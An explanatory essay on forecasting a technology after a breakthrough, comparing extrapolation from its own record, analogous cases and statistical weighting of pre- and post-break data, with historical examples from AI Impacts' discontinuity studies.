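# Forecasting a technology after a breakthrough: its own record or the record of similar technologies

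## What can a forecaster extrapolate from after a breakthrough?

Technology forecasters try to estimate how good, cheap or common a technology will be at a later date. Some question experts, and others work from measurements, often by trend extrapolation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, describes trend extrapolation as fitting a line or curve to past data and extending it into the future, and notes that success depends on picking a suitable curve. This is easy enough while progress is steady, but it gets hard when a breakthrough puts the newest measurement far above the old curve, because the forecaster then has to decide which data the new curve should follow.

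A trend is the regular part of the change in a measured quantity, such as four points or ten percent a year. A step change is a single advance that puts the quantity well above what its past trend implied. A level shift is a step change after which progress resumes at the old rate from the higher starting point. A rate change is a lasting change in how fast the quantity improves, with or without a level shift. SAS's manual page *Using Predictor Variables* similarly distinguishes a point event (a strike that halts production for a while), a step (a tax increase that moves a series to a new level) and a "ramp" (a change of trend).

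### Logarithmic scales and ceilings

Many technologies improve exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. In the familiar case of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grows by about 40 percent a year, so its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is about two years. Costs can fall in the same way. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Since 1980 the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10 percent a year, halving roughly every seven years.

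That series is nearly useless on an ordinary graph, because the early fall takes up most of the height and the later decades look flat. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so constant percentage growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. A level shift appears as a vertical step between two parallel lines, and a rate change appears as a bend.

Confusing a level shift with a rate change can cause a small or large error, depending on how far ahead one forecasts. If a quantity doubles every two years, a level shift that multiplies it by four puts it permanently four years ahead of schedule. A rate change that cuts the doubling time to one year, with no jump, gives the same value after four years, 16 times the starting value. After ten years, the level shift has produced a 128-fold improvement and the rate change a 1,024-fold one.

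Some scores have a ceiling, such as 100 percent on a test, so their gains must eventually slow. These scores usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hard questions remain. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so a forecaster with data only from that part cannot tell from the data when gains will slow.

### Four forecasts from one record

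In an invented example, the best score on a test, in percent of questions answered correctly, rises by 4 points a year: 20, 24, 28, 32, 36, 40. The next year, a new system scores 60, which is 16 points above the 44 expected from the old trend and four years early. What will the best score be three years from now?

| What happens after the jump | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
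| It was a one-off, and progress stalls | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The old rate resumes from the new level (4 points a year) | 64 | 68 | 72 |
| Progress matches analogous cases, which gained 10 points a year after their jumps | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| The jump repeats every year (20 points a year) | 80 | 100 | 100 |

All four forecasts are consistent with all seven measurements and differ only about future years, so no test of fit can rank them. Next year's result will help, but it may not settle the question. If scores vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to progress, a 62 could fit either a stall or the old rate, because it is halfway between the scores expected from each.

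A forecaster who uses a formula still makes a choice, though a less visible one, by deciding how many years of data to include. Farmer and Lafond forecast the logarithm of a technology's cost by taking the latest value and adding the average past yearly change for each year ahead. Applied to raw points in the invented example, this rule averages five changes of 4 and one of 20, gets 6.7 points a year, and forecasts 80. If the forecaster averages only the last three changes, the same rule gives 88. An ordinary regression line through all seven points gives 69, and it also puts the current score at 51 when the actual score is 60. None of these forecasts matches any of the four stories in the table. The formula spreads the jump over however many years the forecaster includes.

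The choice of scale also matters, at least near the maximum score. Repeating the jump reaches 100 after two years only because the table measures progress in points. Progress can also be measured in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 40 to 60 percent raises the odds from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. Repeating that factor each year gives scores of about 77, 88 and 94. Using odds barely changes the old-rate forecast, which moves from 72 to 71.

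### What each choice rests on

After a breakthrough, a forecaster has three sources of evidence. The old record is the technology's measurements before the step change, here six scores. The new record is its measurements after the step change, here the single score of 60. Analogous cases are other technologies or projects that went through a comparable step change and whose later course is known.

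There is a respectable argument for forecasting a stall. The new system may have brought forward gains that were coming anyway, by combining ideas that several groups would have combined over the next few years. In that case the old trend line still holds in the long run, and the score stays at 60 until the line reaches it. Farmer and Lafond describe this disagreement in statistical terms. Fitting a fixed trend line assumes that shocks pass, so the forecast returns to the line, which gives 56 in three years' time, lower than the score already achieved. Treating the series as a random walk with drift assumes that shocks last, so the forecast starts from the current score. On their cost data the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. That is some reason to start from 60 and add to it, though it doesn't show how much to add. People who forecast a stall typically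 overlook that whatever produced 4 points a year before the jump is probably still at work.

Adding the old rate is attractive because that rate is based on five yearly changes, while the repeated jump is based on one. Budgets and research groups rarely change overnight, and if they drove the old progress, they should keep driving it. Farmer and Lafond offer some support too. They found that breaks in the trends of several technologies were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts overall. I would not rely heavily on that finding for the years just after a breakthrough, since they did not model the breaks separately and their result averages over all the years in the data.

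The main risk in using the old record is that it describes a superseded method. If the 4 points a year came from hand-tuning a technique that the new system doesn't use, the average measures the results of work that nobody does any more. But dropping the old record means losing useful evidence. SAS points out that once a forecaster models a change of trend at some date, the trend before that date has no influence on the forecast.

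 Declaring a rate change therefore means giving up everything the old record had to offer about speed and living on whatever has come since.

Forecasters usually have very little data from after a breakthrough. Those data are the only direct evidence about the new method, which is a reason to take the 20-point jump seriously as a rate of progress. But forecasters cannot tell from one jump whether it was a one-time gain or the start of faster progress. The jump is also subject to a selection effect, because people start forecasting a technology when its last result was exceptional, and exceptional results tend to include some luck that does not repeat. Forecasters were in about this position after the protein-structure program AlphaFold made its first jump in 2018.

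Analogous cases can show what happens after a jump, which a technology's own record from before the jump cannot. A reference class is a set of past cases from which a forecaster takes an average or a base rate. Pooling means combining a technology's own data with data from such cases, and it is attractive when records are short. Farmer and Lafond pooled 53 technologies to test their method because their series were often only 15 or 20 points long.

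*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2013) describes a British rule that corrects a project's cost estimate using the overruns of a reference class of comparable finished projects. A funder who will accept a 50 percent risk of overrun adds 15 percent to the estimate for a road, and one who will accept only a 20 percent risk adds 32 percent. For a railway, the addition at 50 percent risk is 40 percent, so moving a project from the road class to the railway class nearly triples the correction.

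The class has a spread as well as an average. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), another paper on infrastructure, a reference class should pull the best guess towards the class average and widen the range around it. Suppose the analogous cases in the invented example averaged 10 points a year but ranged from 2 to 18. The forecast should then run from 66 to the ceiling, with 90 as its centre.

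The earlier cases may also differ from this one in the respect that matters. They may have gained 10 points a year because funding rose sharply after their jumps, and no such funding is coming this time. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) uses Tesla's share price to show how hard it can be to find similar cases. The shares stood at $1,800 after a year in which they had spent 90 percent of the time between $200 and $1,000, so the company's own past prices were a bad guide. Few stocks had risen ninefold in a year, and all of them were very different from Tesla. Manheim concludes that choosing a reference class already requires a model of what drives the outcome.

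### Inside and outside views

Forecasters often hear that they should "take the outside view", a phrase from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman illustrates it with a school textbook that he and a team began in the 1970s. After about a year they had written a couple of chapters, and each member privately estimated how long a finished draft would take. The answers centred on two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams, and learned that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

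The team's own estimate was the inside view, built from the details of its project. The estimate based on other teams was the outside view, which ignores most of those details and uses the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside estimate a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen class of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies. He says the team's own estimate went wrong because the team extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were easier than the later ones.

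So in the original story, extrapolating from one's own record belongs to the inside view. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers also list "extrapolating trends" among the inside methods, in a 2002 review that Hanson (2005) quotes in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*.

Other writers count a subject's own record as an outside view. The LessWrong reference entry *inside outside view* cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked about similar earlier work, they said that they usually finished one day before. Their own history was the outside view, and it was very accurate. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) gives as outside views both the time that similar projects took and the long record of Moore's law in its serial-speed form (the speed of a single processor). That trend had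 held for decades through several physical designs, which suggested that it would probably hold through the next. It broke down in 2004 because of energy use and heat. Engineers had seen the problem coming, although a later search of industry roadmaps, reported in the comments on the essay, found only warnings that progress might stall, not outright predictions that it would.

In the invented example, a forecaster can defend both 72 and 90 as the outside view, so telling people to take the outside view does not help them choose. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method. Extending the old rate is trend extrapolation. Borrowing a rate from a large set of closely similar cases is reference class forecasting, and borrowing it from a handful of looser ones is analogy, which deserves less trust. Muehlhauser offers a test that is more useful than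 these labels, which is that an outside view works best when the past cases share a causal structure with what is being predicted. By that test, 72 deserves more weight if the new system improves by the same means as the old ones did, and 90 deserves more if the analogous cases sped up for a reason that also applies here.

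## Does a jump usually bring a new rate of progress?

The forecast of 90 in the invented example assumes that technologies speed up after a jump. The research group AI Impacts collected cases that can test this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020 to help judge how abruptly artificial intelligence might improve. Grace (2020) summarized the cases in *Discontinuous progress in history* and noticed that sharp changes in the rate of progress nearly always came with a jump. If the relationship is real, she wrote, a jump greatly raises the chance of more fast progress. She called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

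### How AI Impacts sizes a jump

The researchers measure the size of a jump in years. They divide the new gain by the average yearly progress before the jump, then subtract the number of years the gain actually took. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers call a jump of ten years or more a discontinuity, and one of a hundred years or more a large discontinuity. The jump from 40 to 60 in the invented example would not qualify, because it put the score only four years ahead.

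When a jump is measured in years of progress at the old rate, it looks enormous if the old rate was tiny. The Washington Monument rose only about nine metres above the previous record, the spire of Lincoln Cathedral. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* still counts this as more than a century of progress, because record heights had barely increased for thousands of years.

The result also depends on the curve fitted to past data. The researchers use a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly have another shape. Using this method, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* reports 17 jumps of between ten and a hundred years in two measures of British warship size. The same data show no jump of more than ten years when the curve is a hyperbola, which climbs ever faster towards a fixed date. But the hyperbola also implies infinitely large ships in about 1869,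 so forecasters should not have relied on it for long.

Many of the jumps stand out only against a short, patchy or erratic record. Grace therefore marks a jump as "robust" if it clearly left an established trend. That is a researcher's judgement, with no statistical test behind it. Ten events produced a robust jump of at least a century:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
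| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
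| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these are jumps only on a narrow measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

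The events come from 38 trends, which the researchers did not pick at random. They collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt change from acquaintances, social media, a public bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, then pursued some of those with usable data. Twelve trends (32 percent) had a large robust jump, and 20 (53 percent) had a jump of some kind. AI Impacts treats these shares as loose upper bounds for technology in general.

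A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an essay that draws heavily on the same cases, objected that computers, guns and mobile phones were important and arrived without a jump. The objection is fair, but it concerns how often jumps happen, and a forecaster who has already seen one wants to know what comes next. On that question, the more likely bias is that people remember the jumps that led to further progress and forget the ones that didn't. Finding cases through image searches may add to this bias, because a sharp bend in a graph can look much like a step.

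### Which share does a forecaster need?

Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed relatively sharply at some point. In 14 of them (93 percent), at least one such change coincided with a jump. But a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps bring a change of rate, which this count doesn't measure.

Counted by trend, that share is 14 of 20, or 70 percent. Of the 18 trends with no jump, only one, probably the land speed record, seems to have had a sharp change of rate. Its gains rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time the first jet-propelled cars appeared. On this count, jumps and rate changes clearly go together.

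But a trend counts towards the 70 percent (14 of 20 trends) if any one of its jumps came with a rate change, and 14 of the 20, not necessarily the same ones, had two or more jumps. Counted by jump, the share is at least 16 percent, or 14 of 88. It could be higher because some trends may have had several jumps that came with a rate change, and Grace did not report how many. The share of events is less clear. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, and a single event can change several trends, as the 1919 flight did for both passengers and weapons. If each of the 14 trends had one jump that came with a rate change, and each of those jumps came from a different event, the share would be 22 percent. Shared events would lower it.

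The 16 percent figure is also flawed, because two warship trends supply 17 of the 88 jumps and four overlapping measures of structure height supply at least 20 more. Many of those are small or doubtful jumps that nobody would call breakthroughs. The right figure for a real breakthrough is probably between 16 and 70 percent, and these counts can't narrow it much further.

The method also produces part of the link between jumps and rate changes. When progress speeds up, the AI Impacts researchers keep measuring against the old, slow trend until they have two fast points, and they start the new trend only at the third. They therefore tend to record a change in rate alone as a jump. In the example above, suppose there was no leap, but just after the measurement of 600 the quantity began to rise by 40 units a year instead of 2. Five years later it would stand at 800, and the researchers would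 record a jump of 95 years. Nobody could distinguish this from a sudden leap without measurements from the years in between.

In general, if the rate rises by a factor *r* and the next measurement comes *g* years later, the apparent jump is (*r* − 1) × *g* years. Tripling the rate is therefore enough to reach the ten-year threshold when measurements are five years apart. Many historical records have longer gaps, so some of the 14 coincidences were probably inevitable. This would also explain why land speed is an exception. Its records came so close together that no single car was far above the long-run line, even though the rate of progress rose ninetyfold.

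### Newcomers that cross a threshold

A forecaster can do better than using an average share by asking what caused the jump. Atlantic crossings have unusually full records from before and after the jump. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* reports that steamships took more than ten days in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots, roughly four times the liners' record speed.

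Grace points out that aircraft were fast enough to beat the Atlantic speed record years before they had the range to cross. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, a speed that liners did not average until 1909, but it flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aircraft kept getting faster in the meantime, so once they could cross, the record rose by sixteen years of gains in speed at once.

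A forecaster in 1919 could have extended the past trend for ships or the one for aircraft. AI Impacts' jump of 351 years implies that ships had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. Aircraft had gone from about 26 knots (30 miles per hour) to 106 in sixteen years, or 5 knots a year. The forecasts below start at 106 knots and add each rate, and are shown next to the records that AI Impacts collected.

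| Year | Actual record (knots) | Forecast from ships | Forecast from aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1938 | 174 | 110 | 201 |
| 1945 | 288 | 112 | 236 |
| 1973 | 1,035 | 118 | 376 |

Projecting the aircraft rate gives speeds within 20 percent of the actual record in 1938 and 1945, while projecting the ship rate gives speeds more than a third too low in 1938 and more than half too low in 1945. Neither projection predicts the 1973 record, set by the supersonic airliner Concorde. The comparison is rough because the 1903 figure is a top speed over a short distance and the 1919 figure is an average over an ocean. The result also depends on projecting the speeds in a straight line. Projecting the same aircraft data at a constant percentage, about 9 percent a year, would have put the record above 1,000 knots by 1945. Still, both aircraft projections predicted large gains after 1919, while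 the ship projection predicted almost none.

The gains in speed eventually ended. A military jet, the SR-71, crossed the Atlantic at 1,569 knots in 1974, but for most passengers flights had already stopped getting faster. The Conversation's *Air travel is in a rut* reports that flight times halved between the 1930s and the early 1960s and have stayed about the same for sixty years. When Concorde retired in 2003, the flight from London to New York went from three hours back to around seven. Fortune (2025) describes a University of Cambridge proposal to fly about 15 percent slower, which would add some 50 minutes to an Atlantic crossing and cut fuel use by 5 to 7 percent. Because of fuel use and emissions, airlines may not want speeds to start rising again.

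The intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold in 1957. The fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic had been an aircraft at 288 knots, and the Soviet R-7 missile probably travelled at about 10,000. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. By Grace's estimate, even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, so the first missile with enough range was certain to beat aircraft by a huge margin. She argues that anyone who watched rockets gaining on aircraft could have forecast the jump.

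The same person would have been wrong to extend the rocket trend beyond 1957. Modern missiles are not much faster than the early ones may have been, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, likely because extra speed is of little use once a missile can reach its target. A new technology's early record can help a forecaster estimate when it will overtake the old one and by how much, but how much it improves after that depends on whether anyone wants better performance.

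### Projects far ahead of their market

The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship when it launched in 1858. Brunel meant it for the long voyage to the Far East, but that route never had enough traffic to justify it. It ran at a loss until its owners sold it in 1864, and it then laid telegraph cables, including the second one across the Atlantic.

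Shipbuilders returned to smaller ships after the *Great Eastern*. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists it at 18,915 gross tons (a measure of internal volume), compared with 10,499 for the *City of Paris* in 1889 and 14,349 for the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* in 1897. A longer ship appeared only in 1899, and one of greater tonnage only in 1901.

AI Impacts estimated that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early, yet other builders caught up in about 40. The researchers had no long record for ships in general and used British warships as a stand-in, which probably explains much of the gap between the two figures. Nuño Sempere's independent check in *Discontinuous Progress* used length instead and found a jump of about 40 years. Other ships then took 41 years to pass the *Great Eastern*. On that measure, the old trend continued and reached the record about when it would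 have without the jump, as in the forecast of a stall in the invented example.

Brunel's two earlier liners measured 1,340 tons in 1838 and 3,270 in 1845. An exponential through those two points reaches about 22,000 tons by 1860, so the *Great Eastern*, though a jump for shipping as a whole, was roughly on Brunel's own trend. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, but they fit the idea that the jump came from Brunel's own ambitions, which other shipowners had no reason to keep funding.

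The Paris Gun has a similar history. The German army used it in 1918 to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells climbed to about 42 kilometres. They carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. A rocket, the V-2, set the next altitude record 24 years later.

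The pyramids are a less clear case, because the jump did bring a faster rate of progress, but only for a while. The tallest structures had taken about seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13 before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5. Over about a century, Egyptian builders then raised the record to 146.5 metres, a gain of more than 0.8 metres a year. That record stood for almost four millennia, until Lincoln Cathedral passed it in 1311. The only building that came close in between was the Lighthouse of Alexandria, about 350 feet (107 metres) tall, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Race to the Sky*. Someone who adopted the new rate after Djoser would have been right for a few generations and badly wrong after that. Grace counts sharp changes of rate without considering how long they lasted.

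AI Impacts classes trends such as size, height and altitude as "features", meaning qualities that are good to have but are not the main point of the activity. The study's 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and its other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The six trends that came closer to a product's actual purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, had two jumps in total, neither of them large. Builders can often push a single feature far ahead by spending more or by sacrificing accuracy or usefulness, and rivals then have little reason to follow. It is therefore worth checking what a record-breaking project gave up.

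### A new process with room to improve

Light intensity looks like the clearest case of a jump that led to faster progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* traces the most intense artificial light from the burning glasses of ancient Greece, and finds growth of at most about 0.4 percent a year until 1943. Around that time, scientists on the American atomic bomb project needed extremely bright flashes to take high-speed photographs of explosions. They surrounded high explosive with argon gas, which the shock heated to about 25,000 kelvin, and the flash put the record about 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend.

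From 1943 to 2008, intensity grew by an average of 90 percent a year, according to Grace. The case study itself gives 190 percent, which cannot be right, because that rate would multiply intensity by about 10^30 over 65 years, and the same study gives the best lasers only about 10^16 times the intensity of the argon flash. An increase of 10^16 works out at about 76 percent a year. Both 76 and 90 percent are far above the earlier rate of 0.4 percent.

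The jump and the faster rate came from different inventions, though. The argon flash, which made the jump, was a new version of the old method of heating something until it glows, and light sources of that kind have hardly improved since. The faster growth came from the laser, which first worked in 1960. Lasers produce light in a much more orderly way and are not bound by the limits on glowing matter, so engineers could keep increasing their power. By AI Impacts' measure the laser was not a jump, partly because the researchers compared it with a steep new trend through the arc lamp of 1936 and the argon flash. A forecaster who predicted faster progress after seeing the flash in 1943 would have been right only seventeen years later, and because of the laser. In high-temperature superconductors, by contrast, the same family of materials produced both the jump and the faster rate.

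The laser's early rate of progress did not last. AI Impacts reports that maximum intensity doubled every four months on average for the first fifteen years, but only once a year on average over roughly five decades. These rounded figures imply 45 doublings in the first fifteen years and about 50 over the whole period, so nearly all of the doublings came early. A forecaster in the mid-1970s who extrapolated from this long and consistent record would have greatly overestimated later progress.

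Physics offered some guidance that neither the laser's own record nor the record of similar technologies could. Charles Townes, one of the scientists behind the laser, recalled that his team expected "a lot of power" before they had built one, and fairly simple calculations were enough to show why. Few others realized this. When Theodore Maiman sent *Physical Review Letters* his report of the first working laser, the journal rejected it, and one of its editors later explained that the work had seemed like more of the same.

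## How much of the old record should be kept?

A forecaster who cannot tell whether a jump has changed the rate of progress must decide how much weight to give the old record. Economists face the same problem when a policy or a crisis changes how an economy behaves. They call such a lasting change a break, and their standard remedy is to estimate when it happened and drop all earlier data. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that this can make forecasts worse. Old data bias a forecast towards a rate that may no longer hold, but they also reduce its variance, because luck affects an average of many measurements less than an average of a few. If the rate has changed only a little, the lower variance can reduce the forecast error by more than the bias increases it.

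### Working out the best weight

Suppose a score rose by an average of 4 points a year for 20 years, and by an average of 12 points a year in the three years since. Yearly gains vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 6 points, so about two thirds fall within 6 points of the average. How far one year's gain falls from the average has no effect on the next year's.

Let *n*₁ be the number of old gains, *n*₂ the number of new ones, *s* the standard deviation of a single gain and *d* the true change in the rate. An average of *n* independent gains has a variance of *s*²/*n*, which is 36/20 = 1.8 for the old average and 36/3 = 12 for the new one.

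The forecaster puts a weight *w* on the new average and 1 − *w* on the old one. As an estimate of the current rate, the new average has no bias and the old one is off by *d*, so the combination is off by (1 − *w*)*d*. Squaring that bias and adding the variances gives the mean squared error of the estimated rate:

(1 − *w*)² (*d*² + *s*²/*n*₁) + *w*² *s*²/*n*₂

With only the new gains, *w* is 1 and the error is *s*²/*n*₂, or 12. Averaging all 23 gains equally means setting *w* to *n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), or 0.13. Comparing the two errors shows that averaging everything is better when

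*d*² < *s*² (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The right-hand side is 13.8 here, so the threshold for *d* is about 3.7 points a year. If the true rate has changed by less than that, all 23 gains together give a better estimate of the current rate than the last three alone.

The forecaster can also choose a weight in between. The error is smallest when

*w* = (*s*²/*n*₁ + *d*²) / (*s*²/*n*₁ + *s*²/*n*₂ + *d*²)

Setting *d* to 8, the difference between the two averages, gives 65.8/77.8, or about 0.85. The estimated rate is then about 10.8 points a year. The next table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for several sizes of true change.

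| True change in rate | Best weight on new gains | Error, new gains only | Error, all 23 gains | Error, best weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.13 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 3.3 |

The old record helps a lot if the rate has barely changed and very little if it has changed a lot. Averaging everything is also riskier than using only the new gains, because its error keeps growing with the size of the change. Using only the new gains gives a typical error of 3.5 whatever happened to the rate.

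*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives weights for individual observations that lead to the same formula. Each new gain should count 1 + *n*₁*d*²/*s*² times as much as each old one, or about 37 times in the example. All the old gains get the same small weight, however long ago they happened, because the model assumes a constant rate until the break.

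Pesaran and Timmermann studied a simpler choice, in which the forecaster gives every included observation full weight and decides only how far back to go. Adding one old gain to the three new ones then helps if *d* is below 6.9, while adding all twenty helps only if *d* is below 3.7. If *d* is 5, adding one old gain reduces the mean squared error from 12 to 10.6, but adding all twenty raises it to 20.5. The best window goes further back when the change is small, when there are few new observations, and when the data have become noisier since the break.

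### Why the new rate is probably too high

These calculations treat *d* as known, but the forecaster can only estimate it. The observed difference of 8 points has a standard error of 3.7, which always equals the threshold. Averaging everything is therefore better whenever the true difference is smaller than the standard error of the observed difference. A 95 percent range for *d* runs from about 0.7 to 15.3. At the low end, the best weight on the new gains is 0.16 and the estimated rate is 5.3 points a year. At the high end, the weight is 0.95 and the rate is 11.6 points a year.

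Squaring the observed difference also overstates *d*² on average, because chance errors in the difference don't cancel out once it is squared. The expected excess is 13.8. Subtracting it from the observed square of 64 leaves 50.2, which lowers the weight to 0.81 and the rate to 10.5.

Counting the jump as one of the new gains can cause a much larger error. Suppose the three new gains were 20, 8 and 8, and the 20 was the breakthrough. They still average 12, but the two gains since the breakthrough average 8. Leaving out the jump reduces the observed change in rate from 8 to 4 and the number of new gains from three to two. The threshold for *d* is now 4.4, so an observed change of 4 no longer justifies dropping the old record. The best weight falls to 0.50, and the estimated rate falls from 10.8 to 6.0.

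The jump still matters, because the forecast starts from the higher level it produced. Including the jump in the rate as well amounts to predicting another of the same size every three years. A forecaster who expects more jumps can estimate their frequency from the whole record. One jump in 23 years, at 16 points above the usual gain, adds about 0.7 points a year.

The selection effect that exaggerates a jump can also exaggerate the gains after it. If gains are normally distributed and the rate has stayed at 4, the last three gains will average 12 or more about 1 percent of the time. Someone who follows a hundred technologies, none of which has changed pace, should expect about one to have such a record, and may well mistake it for a breakthrough.

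Selection also makes real changes look too big. Suppose the true change is 4 points a year, and forecasters notice a change only when the observed difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 20 old gains and three new ones, the difference must be at least 7.3 points. Forecasters will notice about one such change in five, and the observed difference in those cases will average 9.3 points, more than twice the true change.

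Forecasters add to this bias when they start the new record in the year that makes the contrast with the old one greatest. It is safer to date the break by something other than the scores, such as the release of a new method. It is safer still to use gains measured after people first noticed the break, because those gains did not draw attention to it.

### How errors grow with the horizon

A forecast for *h* years ahead adds *h* times the estimated rate to the latest score, so any error in the rate is multiplied by *h*, and the squared error by *h*². Luck in the coming years partly cancels out, so its variance grows only in proportion to *h*. The mean squared error of the forecast is therefore *h*² times the mean squared error of the rate, plus *h* times *s*².

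With the best weight and a true change of 8, the typical error is 6.8 points after one year, mostly from that year's luck. After ten years it is 37 points, and error in the estimated rate accounts for about three quarters of the mean squared error. Averaging all 23 gains would give a typical error of 9.3 points after one year and 73 after ten. The choice of whether to count the jump among the new gains moved the rate from 10.8 to 6.0, which changes the forecast by about 5 points after one year and 48 after ten.

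For a quantity that grows exponentially, the same calculations apply to its logarithm, so an error in the growth rate compounds. A forecaster who expects growth of 40 percent a year when the true rate is 25 percent will overestimate the quantity by a factor of about three after ten years.

### How soon can a test detect a break?

Waiting for a statistical test to confirm the new rate can take years. Suppose the rate has risen by 8 points and the forecaster knows exactly when. The usual 5 percent test has about a 26 percent chance of detecting the change after one new gain, 58 percent after three and 82 percent after six. For a rise of 4 points, which would double the old rate, the chance is only 56 percent even after twenty new gains.

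Detecting a change also doesn't show that dropping the old data would improve the forecast. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) presents a test for this. An ordinary test checks for any change, whereas this one checks whether the change is large enough for a forecast from the new data to beat one from the full record. When the date of the change is known, the test statistic (the squared observed difference divided by its squared standard error) must exceed 7.00 instead of the usual 3.84. In the example it is 64/13.8, or about 4.6, which is enough to conclude that the rate has changed but not that the old record does more harm than good. The forecaster's best guess can still be that the new gains alone would give a better forecast, because a 5 percent test requires much stronger evidence than a best guess does.

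If the forecaster has to search the data for the date of the break, Boot and Pick's critical value rises even higher, to 11.37 for a break 85 percent of the way through a long record. The test has to be stricter because a search across many dates is more likely to find a steep stretch that arose by chance. An uncertain date also makes the new-data forecast less accurate, because the forecaster may cut the record in the wrong place. The true change at which the two forecasts are equally good therefore rises from 1 standard error to about 1.2 for a late break, and to about 3 for a break 15 percent of the way through.

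Tests that search for the date of a break usually ignore the ends of the record, where a break would leave too few observations on one side. Boot and Pick left out the first and last 15 percent. In a record of 23 gains, that rules out any break with fewer than four gains after it, so their search would exclude the break in the example.

Recent breaks are also hard to date. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated records of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, and a standard method put the break at observation 62 on average. Part of the error may arise because they appear to count runs in which the method found no break as date zero. With 200 observations and a break at the midpoint, the average estimate was within two observations of the true date.

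### Methods that do not need a break date

*Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) studied a way to forecast without choosing a single start date for the data. The forecaster makes one forecast from the latest few observations, another from a slightly longer window, and so on back to the full record, then averages the forecasts. Recent observations count for more because they appear in every window, while old ones appear in only a few.

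Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich offer another solution, which they call robust weights. They treat the break as equally likely at any point in the record and average the best weights for each possible date. In a long record, the size of the break hardly affects the result, and an observation's weight depends only on its position. The weight rises slowly through the early years and steeply near the end.

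Exponential smoothing is an older method that reduces the weight of each observation by a fixed percentage for every year of age. The table shows these methods applied to the 23 gains, assuming every old gain is exactly 4 and every new one is exactly 12.

| Method | Total weight on the three new gains | Estimated rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All gains count equally | 0.13 | 5.0 |
| Exponential smoothing, 5 percent less weight per year of age | 0.21 | 5.6 |
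| Average over windows of 3 to 23 gains | 0.32 | 6.6 |
| Robust weights | 0.37 | 6.9 |
| Best weight if the true change is 8 | 0.85 | 10.8 |
| New gains only | 1.00 | 12.0 |

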